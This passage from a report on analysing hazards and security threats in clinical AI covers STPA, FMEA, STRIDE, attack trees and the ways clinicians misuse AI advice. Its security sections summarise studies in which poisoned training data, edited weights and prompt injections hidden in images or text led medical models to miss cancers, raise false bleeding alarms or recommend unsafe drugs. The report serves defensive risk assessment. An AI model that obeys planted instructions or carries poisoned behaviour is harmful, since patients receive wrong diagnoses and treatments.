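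The invented hospital divides its one-hour target into a time limit for each step. The nurse has 10 minutes to call the doctor, the doctor has 30 minutes to examine the patient and prescribe, the pharmacy has 10 minutes to release the drug or raise a query, and the nurse has 10 minutes to give the drug once it is released. Doctors have two hours to answer a pharmacy query. To avoid pestering staff, the software silences the alert for six hours once a doctor prescribes an antibiotic.

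| Time | Event | What people assume |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The software alerts the nurse | |
| 02:10 | The nurse calls the doctor | |
| 02:40 | The doctor prescribes a type of penicillin, and the software silences the alert | The doctor assumes the patient will have the drug within 20 minutes |
| 02:50 | The pharmacist sees a penicillin allergy in the record, holds the prescription and sends the doctor a query | The pharmacist assumes the query is routine, because the prescription doesn't mention sepsis |
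| 03:00 | The nurse sees "antibiotic prescribed" on the screen | The nurse assumes the drug is on its way |
| 04:50 | The doctor, who has been with another emergency, replies that the "allergy" was only an upset stomach | |
| 05:00 | The pharmacy releases the drug | |
| 05:10 | The nurse gives the drug | |

The patient waits three hours and ten minutes, although everyone kept within their time limits and the software followed its specification. The doctor had asked the patient about the allergy, and the pharmacist was right to query it. But the time limits add up to an hour only if nobody raises a query.

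An FMEA might have included "the pharmacy releases the drug late", especially if the team used guide words. The combination of the pharmacist's hold and the silent period would be harder to spot. Both are safeguards (the silent period protects staff from too many alerts), so neither looks like a failure on its own row.

The team can use the scenario to propose changes. The software could silence the alert only when the nurse records a dose. The prescription could state that the patient may have sepsis, and the pharmacy could copy its queries to the nurse. The team then has to analyse these changes. For example, if a nurse gives the drug but records it late, the alert will sound again, and a colleague might give a second dose.

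### What PHASE changes for machine learning

STPA is best known for its use in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted it for AI in a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). They tried the method on a Dutch model for predicting sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian insulin-dosing algorithm and software that generates images from text. STPA's four steps needed only a few changes.

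One was to count losses other than physical injury. The analysis of the sepsis alert for babies included lost time, damage to the doctor's credibility and breaches of privacy. The analysis of the insulin system also included the patient's comfort and autonomy.

PHASE also extends the analysis to the people who build the model, with separate control diagrams for data collection, model development and use. In the sepsis project, the developers wanted to predict infection before doctors suspected it. An unsafe action at the data stage would be to train the model on variables that reveal a doctor's suspicion, such as an order for a blood culture. The model could then look accurate in testing, but doctors would already suspect the infections it flagged. An analysis that started with the finished alert could easily miss this. Rismani and colleagues found that the teams who build models often have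 no way to send feedback to the teams who collected the data.

Under the guideline, analysts must also decide whether the AI directs people or informs them. If the hospital requires doctors to act on an alert, the software belongs above the doctor in the diagram. If doctors can ignore the alert, it is only feedback. On the invented ward, the software sits above the nurse because the rules require the nurse to call the doctor.

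Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that this language of control and feedback captures collaborative decisions poorly, such as when a nurse and a doctor work out together what is wrong with a patient. The evidence for PHASE is also thin. The lead author carried out the case studies, and the sepsis analysis relied mainly on a published paper and a meeting with the project's developers. Four graduate students tested an early draft of the guideline. This evidence shows that people can apply the steps to AI, but gives little indication of how many real hazards a hospital team would find.

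### Findings from clinical systems

The largest clinical analysis here comes from Massachusetts General Hospital, which was introducing online adaptive radiotherapy with a treatment system from one vendor and a record system from another. In *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, Foote, McClatchy and colleagues (2025) identified 119 control actions and 496 ways they could be unsafe.

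Many of the unsafe actions involved information that staff had to transfer between systems. For example, a therapist might forget to copy the instructions for positioning a patient into the treatment system, or not know where to enter them. The most common causes were distraction or accidental omission (20.1%), rushing (17.2%) and poor training (15.9%). Most of the unsafe actions came from how people and systems interacted, and relatively few from the system itself failing.

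Delay or strain on the workflow made up 61.3% of the hazards the team assigned, compared with 35.8% for wrongly delivered radiation. Delay matters because a patient's anatomy may change while they wait on the couch, so a plan that was right when the physicist checked it may no longer fit when treatment starts.

The hospital's remedies relied mainly on people. It introduced staff credentialing, had trained physicists review plans before the doctor did, and added a short team meeting before each treatment. Automation was the least common remedy, because the workflow was already highly automated and many of the problems came from people not reviewing its output. Foote and colleagues could not measure how much these steps reduced errors, because the workflow and the analysis were changing at the same time.

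*Hazard Analysis of Health Information Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* (Kim, MIT, 2025) presents a control structure for electronic health records that extends beyond the hospital to software vendors, insurers, standards bodies and regulators. In one example, an alert reminds clinicians to order a blood test for patients who have been on a certain drug for some time. It finds them by the drug's internal ID code. If the code changes and the hospital's IT team doesn't update the alert's rule, the alert stops appearing.

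Kim lists several reasons why the IT team might not update the rule, even when the drug database correctly shows the new code. The team may believe that another group has already updated it, or all software changes may be temporarily frozen. The team may also take a lack of alerts as a sign that the rule is working. The proposed remedies include making the IT team clearly responsible for keeping the record in line with data standards, and warning staff not to rely on a rule that nobody has updated. The analysis illustrates how such a failure could happen, but includes no figures for how often it does.

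*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) covers the narrower problem of how a doctor uses a diagnosis from image-reading software, together with the software's explanation of it. It identifies 12 unsafe control actions and 22 loss scenarios. In one scenario, the doctor misreads a technically correct explanation because it doesn't match how they think about the problem.

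These findings led to six design guidelines. The software should explain its results clearly, show its status and how reliable its output is, and give more detail on request. It should also discourage both too much and too little trust, point out when its explanations conflict, and avoid overloading the doctor.

These results partly reflect how the analysis was set up. It lists a clinician's over-reliance on the software as a hazard. Under Leveson and Thomas's rules, over-reliance is a cause, and the hazard would be something like a patient with melanoma going untreated. The analysis also left out poor data and errors in the algorithm, so it was likely to produce advice about the interface.

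Hagiwara and colleagues also built a prototype that measures how well different explanations agree. On 40 images of skin lesions, they compared two methods for highlighting the areas that influenced the model's diagnosis. The average overlap was only 0.13, where 1 is a perfect match. They treat a score of 0.4 or below as low agreement, which could trigger a warning. But given the reported average and variance (0.01), more than four in five images must have scored below 0.4, and a warning that appeared that often would be of little use to the doctor. Their example of a worrying case scored 0.363, well above average. They have not yet tested the interface with clinicians.

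### Is STPA better at finding hazards?

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the causes that older methods found, plus many more, and took less time and money. They developed and teach the method, so their claim needs independent support. Foote and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of FMEA and STPA in radiotherapy, which concluded that analysts should not expect the two methods to give the same results. It also found that STPA helps with new systems whose failure modes nobody knows yet.

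Foote and colleagues report that over 600 treatment sessions after launch revealed no unsafe actions that their analysis had missed. A team in Würzburg reviewed its FMEA of the same treatment system after a year and found several failures it had not predicted. This difference is weak evidence for STPA, because the Boston team kept adding to its analysis during the first year of treatment and could include problems as they came up, while the Würzburg team was checking a list it had written beforehand. A fairer test would have separate teams use each method on the same system before launch, then compare both lists with the incidents that followed.

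Two other methods focus on the people doing the work. In SHERPA (systematic human error reduction and prediction approach), analysts break a task into small actions and identify the errors someone could plausibly make at each one, such as skipping a check or picking the wrong item. In FRAM (functional resonance analysis method), they examine how everyday work varies and how ordinary variations can combine to cause trouble. The University of York's SAM project applied both methods to clinical scenarios, along with bow-tie analysis, which diagrams an event with its causes on one side and its consequences on the other.

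The sepsis example shows how the methods could complement each other. A team using SHERPA would probably notice that the nurse might not check whether the drug had arrived, but it would find little wrong with the pharmacist, who did the task correctly. A bow-tie diagram would put "no antibiotic within an hour" in the middle and show which safeguards were meant to prevent it, but it would include the pharmacy query as a cause only if someone thought of it.

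With FRAM, the team would ask what usually happens at night. It might learn that experienced nurses phone the pharmacy if a drug hasn't arrived within 15 minutes, which is why these delays rarely last long. The danger would then be greatest when the nurse on duty is temporary and doesn't know to call. With STPA, the team would find that the software gets no information about whether the patient has had the drug, but it would miss the phone calls if it drew the control structure from the written policy.

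### What does it cost?

The Boston team's seven members met for an hour a month for a year, and each spent several hours on the analysis between meetings. If "several" means three, the total is more than 300 staff hours, three or four times the estimate for a small first FMEA, though the Boston analysis covered a much larger process. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) also describe STPA as labour-intensive and note that software developers often lack the expertise to do it well. Both accounts are hard to reconcile with Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA costs less. Their comparisons may have involved experienced analysts, whereas a hospital using STPA for the first time also has to learn the method.

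The analysis relies heavily on judgement, so experience matters. Foote and colleagues had a second physicist and a resident review each step, but they acknowledge that another team might still have got different results.

STPA also has no built-in score for ranking what the team finds, which avoids the false precision of the RPN but leaves a long, unranked list. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking unsafe actions by the losses they could lead to. That doesn't help in the sepsis example, because all four unsafe actions in the table could lead to a patient's death.

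The Boston team added its own filter, setting aside 257 unsafe actions that existing checks would probably catch, which left 239 to discuss. This is practical, but it assumes that the checks will keep working. If physicists later have less time to review plans, some of the 257 will need to be reassessed.

### Can an LLM help with the list?

Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o, an LLM from OpenAI, to carry out much of an STPA for an app that recommends walking trails. It proposed 20 groups of people with an interest in the app, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. The researchers say they would not have thought of some of the hazards, such as the app recommending a trail during dangerous conditions.

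With human supervision, the LLM then merged the 1,159 hazards into 50, so much of the original list was repetition. The researchers explored safeguards for only three of the 50. They adopted, changed or combined several of the LLM's suggestions, and found that others could be impractical, expensive or ineffective. The study shows that an LLM can produce a long list of hazards with little effort, but because no independent experts judged the hazards, it does not show how many were real or what the LLM missed.

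Radiotherapy researchers have tried something similar with FMEA. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2026), Nair, Court and colleagues studied the Radiation Planning Assistant, a tool for planning radiotherapy. Physicists, quality assurance engineers and software developers each used four LLMs to suggest failure modes. The researchers wanted to find new ones that could supplement the experts' own analysis, which is a more useful test than counting every suggestion.

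Even then, the benefit depends on how long it takes to reject the bad suggestions. Suppose an LLM proposes 200 failure modes, and ten are both real and new. If one pharmacist can dismiss each of the other 190 in a minute, the review takes about three hours. If eight people discuss each one for ten minutes, it takes more than 250 staff hours, which is more than the original FMEA took.

Other tools help organise the work. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, present free software that uses LLMs to automate parts of an STPA. *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy* describes a prototype that combines an LLM assistant with a database of failure modes from earlier FMEAs. Radiotherapy staff in several countries found it easy to use, but the developers concluded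 that it needed stronger safeguards against hallucinations. They have not yet tested whether it improves the analysis.

Hong and colleagues warn that people may rely too much on an LLM and so do a more superficial analysis. As a precaution, the team can write its own list before looking at the LLM's, much as the staff in Stockholm wrote down their ideas before anyone spoke. The team also has to supply local knowledge that an LLM can't get from the hospital's written policy, such as the fact that the nurses phone the pharmacy at night.

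## What changes when someone is trying to cause the failure?

FMEA and STPA help a team identify how a system could fail by accident. Much of that analysis still applies when someone is trying to make the system fail, but the team has to judge likelihood differently.

In the invented scribe example, clinicians caught 80% of the wrong drug names. Suppose they catch 90% during the day but only 40% in late clinics, which produce a fifth of the notes. The 80% average is still a good estimate for accidental errors, which occur at the same rate in all clinics. But someone who can alter the drafts would choose the late clinics, where 60% of the changes would get through, compared with an average of 20% across all clinics.

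An attacker can also defeat several safeguards at once. If two checks each miss one error in ten and fail independently, together they miss one in a hundred. But if both checks use the same medication list, a person who changes the list gets past both. Testing is also less reassuring, because an attacker may still find a fault that never turned up in 10,000 ordinary letters.

Past failure rates do not predict attacks, so security analysts ask what access, knowledge and effort an attack would take, and who might want to carry it out.

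### Drawing the system and applying STRIDE

The analyst first draws a data flow diagram with four kinds of element. Entities are outside parties, such as patients and external services. Processes are software that acts on data, data stores hold it, and data flows carry it between the other elements. The analyst then marks the trust boundaries, where data passes between zones with different levels of access or trust.

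STRIDE is a checklist from Microsoft named after six types of threat. It works much like the guide words in SHARD, but its words describe what an attacker might do. The examples in the table apply it to the LLM that drafts discharge summaries.

| Category | Meaning | Example (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | An outsider signs a summary with a ward doctor's login |
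| Tampering | Changing data or software without permission | Someone alters a dose on its way from the drug chart to the LLM |
| Repudiation | Being able to deny an action | Someone rewrites the LLM's standing instructions, and no log shows who did it |
| Information disclosure | Revealing data to the wrong person | A summary contains another patient's HIV result |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | A flood of requests stops the software, and patients go home without a summary |
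| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one should not have | A receptionist's account can edit the drug chart |

Not every threat category applies to every element, so how the analyst draws the system affects which threats the team finds. Nagaraja and Bahsi's *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* (2025) draws the LLM as a process. If it had drawn the LLM as a data store, the checklist would have left out spoofing and elevation of privilege, and with them the possibility that the LLM itself gains unauthorised access to records.

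The placement of boundaries also affects which threats get examined. *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Jaal and Bahsi, 2025) treats an element as secure if it exchanges data only with other elements inside its own boundary. This keeps the list of threats short. But a hospital that applies this rule and draws one boundary around all its staff computers will not examine what a dishonest employee, or someone at an unlocked ward computer, could do.

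### Adding the threats specific to AI

STRIDE predates LLMs, so analysts supplement it with catalogues of attacks on AI. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATLAS, which lists techniques for attacking AI systems. OWASP, a software security foundation, publishes a list of ten leading risks for applications built on LLMs.

Two of the attacks in these catalogues matter most here. In data poisoning, someone puts false or misleading material into a model's training data. In prompt injection, someone adds an instruction to the text or images the model receives while in use. This can work because an LLM receives its instructions together with the material it is meant to process, and may follow an instruction it finds in that material. The attacker can type the instruction directly or hide it in something the system will read later, such as a web page or a scanned letter.

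Nagaraja and Bahsi matched seven of the ten risks on OWASP's 2023–24 list to entries in ATLAS. The other three were insecure handling of the LLM's output, giving the LLM too much freedom to act, and over-reliance by users. They added the first two to their analysis but left out over-reliance because they assumed that the LLM's output was trustworthy. A security team can reasonably narrow its task this way, but the hospital then needs a separate safety analysis to cover automation bias.

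### A worked attack tree

An attack tree starts with the attacker's goal and breaks it down into the conditions and steps needed to reach it. The attacker needs only one branch at an OR node but every branch at an AND node.

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2025), in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, built trees for an assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians. The system has five components:

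- a web application, where people type their questions;
- a healthcare platform, which holds the patient records;
- an orchestrator, which plans the steps, calls other software and passes information to the LLM;
- external resources, such as translation services and medical databases;
- the LLM itself.

They drew eight trust boundaries, for users, the healthcare platform, external resources, the orchestrator, interaction with the LLM, external communication, model management, and data logging. They then considered three goals an attacker might have: intervening in medical procedures, leaking health records, and disrupting access to the system.

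The first goal has five main branches. The outline below follows one of them, tampering with the model, down to the conditions for poisoning it.

- **Intervene in medical procedures** (OR)
  - Inject a prompt
  - Exploit weak separation or control of user sessions
  - Disrupt the orchestrator's tasks or memory
  - Intercept and alter web traffic
  - **Tamper with the model** (OR)
    - Replace the model
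    - Extract the model
    - **Poison the model** (AND)
      - The attacker can reach the training data or the training process
      - The hospital retrains or fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on its own data
      - The hospital checks the training data poorly

A hospital can block poisoning on its own premises by removing any one of the three conditions, for example by never retraining the model, though the developer may still have trained it on poisoned data. Blocking one branch of an OR node leaves the others open.

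For each threat, Nagaraja and Bahsi separate the preconditions, the attack and its final effect. In one example, the precondition is that the system uses outside sources without checking them for hidden instructions. The attacker plants an instruction in a trusted source, and the LLM recommends a drug that is dangerous for the patient. Someone who plants false medical information would exploit the same precondition, so checking outside sources could hinder both attacks.

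Each risk score is likelihood, rated from 1 (rare) to 5 (almost certain), multiplied by impact, rated from 1 (no clinical harm) to 5 (life-threatening harm or failure of the whole system). The likelihood used is that of the most plausible route. The published detailed scores cover only the first goal.

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
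| Corrupted medication advice | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised procedures | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's information affecting another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The first two risks rank highest because of direct prompt injection, which the paper rates at 4 because it takes little skill and only ordinary user access. This rating makes sense if the user is the attacker, such as someone trying to trick a system that renews prescriptions. But to change another person's diagnosis with direct prompt injection, an outsider must first get into that person's session. The paper rates both intercepting web traffic and hijacking a session without inside knowledge at 3. An attack is no easier than its hardest step, so misdiagnosis would score 15 with either method. An attacker could avoid having to enter the session by hiding an instruction in a source the system reads, but the paper does not score this route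 separately.

The scoring also treats insiders inconsistently. On the likelihood scale, an attack that requires insider access scores 1, yet several routes score higher when the attacker is an insider. The scale seems to measure how often insiders attack, while the individual scores seem to measure how easily an insider would succeed. Scoring impact also requires a clinician's judgement. Mixing up two patients' information scores only 3, but the mistake could be fatal if one of them has a severe allergy.

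The ranking also has the same weakness as the RPN, because it multiplies ordinal scores. Nagaraja and Bahsi planned to have clinicians and security specialists check the scores but had not yet done so. Until they do, the tree is more useful than the ranking, because a hospital can check each condition in the tree against its own system.

Nagaraja and Bahsi's companion paper, *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), adds defences to the trees, along with a third kind of node for steps that must happen in a set order. It applies the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams already use to rate software flaws, to estimate how easy each attack is. Many of the attacks pass through a few shared points, so a defence at one of them can obstruct several branches.

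### Do these attacks work on medical AI?

Experiments suggest that poisoning an LLM's training data can take very little material. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, Alber and colleagues replaced or added text so that 0.001% of the training data was medical misinformation, equivalent to a million words in a training set of 100 billion. Harmful responses rose by 4.8%, but scores on standard language tests did not change, so a hospital that relied on those tests would not have detected the problem.

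An attacker with access to the model itself can be more precise. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) describes a method that altered 1.1% of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The researchers tested the method on 1,025 false biomedical statements, and the model still performed well on other biomedical tasks. An attacker can also poison the data used to fine-tune a model. In *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* (2024), models became more likely to discourage COVID-19 vaccination, recommend dangerous drug combinations and suggest unnecessary scans as the share of poisoned examples grew. The larger of two Llama 2 models was no less vulnerable than the smaller one.

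Prompt injection needs no access to the model. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer. Some tests included an instruction to ignore the lesion, either in the accompanying text, in the image or in the image before it. GPT-4o missed 22% of lesions without the instruction and 89% with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, but its miss rate rose from 17% to 57%. Some of the instructions in the images were too small or faint for a person to notice easily.

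Having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer did not work as a defence for three of the models, and neither did telling the model to behave ethically. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical instruction cut the attacks' success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%, which is still far too high for a cancer clinic.

A more recent study, *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), tested models on eight tasks, such as spotting bleeding, using 100 video clips. A misleading text instruction cut Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy from 74% to 26%. The newer Gemini 2.5 Pro did better but still lost almost half its correct answers, falling from 80% to 45%. The attacks could also cause false alarms. When text on the screen claimed that there was bleeding, Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy on clips without any fell from 70% to 3%.

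Attackers can also manipulate written medical advice. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (2025), prompt injection attacks on three commercial LLMs succeeded in 102 of 108 simulated conversations with patients. The six failed attacks were all on the same model. Some of the successful attacks led the models to recommend drugs that are unsafe in pregnancy.

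Neither imaging study included a model released in 2026, so the exact rates may not hold for current systems. The experiments also start after the attacker's instruction has reached the model, so they provide evidence about the attack step in the tree but little evidence about how often someone could meet the preconditions in a working hospital.

For *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* (2026), researchers wrote 500 emergency and inpatient cases, showed models a genuine guideline extract and an altered one for each, and asked the models which one to trust. A hospital could test its own system the same way, using its local guidelines, before it lets an LLM search them.

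### What have attackers of hospitals actually done?

*A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (Rahi, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) compiles 1,214 records of techniques used by 44 hacking groups, malware families and campaigns known to have targeted healthcare. The records cover 2017 to 2024 rather than a full decade. Each record links a technique to an attacker, so the totals do not show how many hospitals were attacked.

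Avoiding detection was the most common purpose, accounting for 15–20% of the techniques each year, although the figure in the paper's discussion is more than a quarter. Twelve of the 44 used valid accounts, which let an intruder look like ordinary staff. Most of the software flaws in the analysis led to one technique, breaking in through an internet-facing system.

The trends over time are less reliable. Techniques for getting into a network fell from 9.0% of the total to zero, although attackers must still have been breaking in. The dates show roughly when someone documented an attacker, and Rahi and colleagues acknowledge that quieter methods leave fewer traces to report.

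The researchers connect these techniques to clinical AI by matching them to ATLAS. MITRE publishes 33 of the links, and they inferred the rest. The matching shows that an intruder could reach an AI system by familiar methods, but the paper describes no case of an intruder attacking a clinical model. None of the experiments above documents an attack that harmed a patient either.

This is weak evidence that no such attack has happened. An altered AI recommendation could look like an ordinary model mistake, and the hospital might never investigate. Medical AI that can carry out tasks by itself also has little history outside research. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 557 studies of such systems and found that they relied mostly on public benchmarks, simulations, old datasets and small expert evaluations.

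Criminals can make money by stealing records or shutting down a hospital's computers, but it is less obvious how they would profit from a wrong diagnosis. For most hospitals, leaked records and loss of access are therefore probably more likely than deliberate misdiagnosis. Both can result from an attack on the wider network that incidentally disables the AI. Someone with a grudge against a particular patient, or a state trying to disrupt healthcare, might try to cause a misdiagnosis instead.

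### Adding attacks to the hazard log

An attack often leads to a hazard that the safety team has already found. In the sepsis example, a real entry in the allergy record delayed the antibiotic by more than two hours, and an attacker could cause the same delay by adding a false entry. The security team can therefore use the unsafe control actions from an STPA as a list of attacker goals and draw an attack tree for each.

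The attack then goes into the hazard log as another cause. The table shows how this might change the entry for the scribe that writes the wrong drug.

| Field in H-014 | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Two drug names sound alike | Someone with a stolen login changes the scribe's drug dictionary |
| Likelihood | One patient harmed per 10,000 notes, from an audit | No reliable rate; the attacker needs one login and access to the dictionary |
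| Severity | Serious | Possibly fatal, because the attacker can choose the drug |
| Existing control | The clinician reads the note | The clinician reads the note, but the attacker can choose a change that is easy to miss |
| Additional control | Software compares the draft with the medication list | The comparison fails if the same login can edit the list, so the hospital separates the permissions |

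Deliberate and accidental failures cause the same harm and share several controls, so a separate security log would duplicate work and could hide conflicts between security and safety. For example, a security team might set a ward computer to lock after a minute to stop intruders, without realising that nurses need it to check doses during an emergency.

Combining the analyses requires people from both fields. Jaal and Bahsi discuss an earlier project that used FMEA with STRIDE and attack trees on an energy grid. They warn that the combination is difficult for security staff who do not know safety methods. In the scribe example, the security specialist would know whether one login opens both the dictionary and the medication list, and the pharmacist would know which two drugs a tired doctor is most likely to confuse.

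## What can go wrong when a clinician acts on AI advice?

In the hazard log for the invented scribe, the main control was a clinician who reads and signs every note. AI that suggests diagnoses and treatments usually depends on the same control, so a threat model has to cover the ways it could fail. The clinician might follow wrong advice, ignore correct advice or miss something the advice left out. They might also steer the model towards their own mistake, or gradually lose the skill they need to check its advice.

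### Following wrong advice

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment on automation bias by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
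|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The figures probably overstate the harm of wrong advice, though. Good suggestions may have raised the scores in the middle column, in which case the gap also includes the benefit of right advice. The suggestions were also simulated, and users would soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong 30% of the time.

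Developers often hope that explanations of a model's predictions will help clinicians notice its errors. Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and her colleagues tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, in a trial that The Hospitalist and McKnight's Senior Living describe. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. The researchers gave explanations to 226 of the clinicians but not to the other 231.

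Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that a standard AI model with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while a biased model without explanations lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding explanations to the biased model gave no significant protection, as accuracy still fell by about nine points, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Some of these explanations exposed the model's flaw by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

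If unbiased predictions raise clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 points and biased ones lower it by nine, the two effects cancel out when about a third of the predictions are biased. A hospital whose model is biased less often than that could see better accuracy overall. But if the bias affects only patients over 80, they bear all of the loss, and the overall average won't show it. The trial could not measure how often this happens in practice, because it used written cases and made half of the AI predictions biased.

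AI advice that is hard to check may be especially risky. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people are more likely to defer to AI when its output is harder to verify. It also describes a simulation in which 223 health professionals were less accurate when given incorrect AI advice than when given no AI advice.

There is less direct evidence for LLMs. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study, tested an LLM that made suggestions while doctors were still questioning the patient, and also found signs of overreliance. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that doctors were copying the LLM's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help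 from the notes of those who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but such a test could easily miss a few notes in which a doctor accepted a dangerous suggestion.

### Advice that is wrong for this patient

Clinicians can catch some kinds of error more easily than others. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) ran an open LLM on the coded records of patients in north-west England in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*. They chose patients with a wide range of complexity and medication risk, and an experienced clinician judged the results for 277 of them.

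The LLM flagged all 206 patients who had a problem that needed action, and wrongly flagged 12 of the 71 who did not. But its output was fully correct, including the proposed action, for only 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%). The researchers found 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them into five types.

| Type of failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence when information was missing | 51 | Withhold methotrexate because of an interaction, without asking a specialist whether the patient's disease might relapse |
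| Applying a guideline without considering the patient | 49 | Restart four kinds of heart medicine in a frail woman of 80 who had stopped them nine months earlier |
| Misunderstanding how care works in practice | 30 | Stop one of two ramipril tablets that together made up the intended dose |
| Factual error | 25 | Claim that a brand of isosorbide mononitrate, a heart drug, contained the blood thinner clopidogrel |
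| An unsafe route to the right goal | 23 | Stop a contraceptive pill before arranging another method |

A pharmacist could find the factual errors, which made up 14% of the total, by looking up the drug. Most of the other errors were advice that would be reasonable for a different patient or at a different time, so a reviewer has to know the patient or find out more to catch them. The LLM had only coded data, without free-text notes, and a clinician who sees the same record may also be unable to tell that the advice is wrong.

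A clinician judged that if staff had followed the advice without checking it, 48.3% of the failures would have caused no harm, 43.5% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. One failure could have caused severe harm, because the LLM recommended stopping verapamil at once without taking into account that the patient needed it to control their heart rate. None seemed likely to cause death. These proportions apply to routine medication reviews, and Normand and colleagues caution that the potential for harm may be greater in emergency prescribing or triage.

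The study also shows how hard it is to review AI output independently. The clinician saw the LLM's answers while judging each patient, and in 95.7% of cases agreed with it on whether there was a problem. The LLM's answers varied from run to run, and the researchers estimated that a fresh set would have matched the clinician's verdicts only 87.8% of the time. The 7.9-point difference suggests that seeing the answers influenced the clinician, even though the clinician's only task was to find faults in them. The LLM may therefore have missed problems that the clinician missed too, so the perfect detection rate needs to be confirmed by someone who reviews the records before seeing the LLM's answers.

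### Ignoring right advice

Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose a sepsis alert covers 1,000 patients, 2% of whom have sepsis. It detects 80% of the patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 85% of those without it (its specificity).

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 147 | 163 |
| No alert | 4 | 833 | 837 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

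Only 16 of the 163 alerts are right, or about one in ten. This proportion, the positive predictive value, depends on how common sepsis is as well as on the software. On a ward where 10% of patients have sepsis, the same software would give 80 true alerts and 135 false ones, so more than a third would be right.

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less as alerts pile up. A nurse who finds nine false alarms for every real one would understandably stop hurrying. At ten minutes each, checking 147 false alerts would take more than 24 hours of staff time. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite studies in which clinicians accepted fewer alerts as the alerts repeated, and in which doctors responded less to AI prompts over a series of colonoscopies. In another study they cite, filtering the alerts moved the work from doctors to other staff.

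Because of this, a more sensitive alert can help fewer patients. Suppose the nurses respond promptly to only half of the 163 alerts and can't tell which ones are real. They reach eight of the 20 patients with sepsis in time. Now suppose the hospital raises the threshold, so that sensitivity falls to 60% but specificity rises to 97%. There are then 12 true alerts and about 29 false ones. If the nurses respond promptly to 90% of these alerts, they reach about 11 patients in time. The response rates here are invented, and the hospital would have to measure its own before choosing a threshold.

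Doctors may also get little benefit from good advice they have asked for. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, some with an LLM and some with only their usual resources. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% with the LLM and 74% without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. The LLM alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who used it may have rejected good suggestions or asked questions that didn't bring them out, but a score for the final answer doesn't show which happened.

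### Missing what the advice leaves out

A clinician who checks every recommendation an AI system makes can still fail to notice that one is missing. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured both harmful and missing recommendations with a benchmark based on 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, three doctors, at least two of them specialists, rated a list of possible actions by how much benefit or harm each would bring. A system made an error of commission if it recommended something harmful, and an error of omission if it left out something the patient needed. An error counted as severe only if all three raters agreed.

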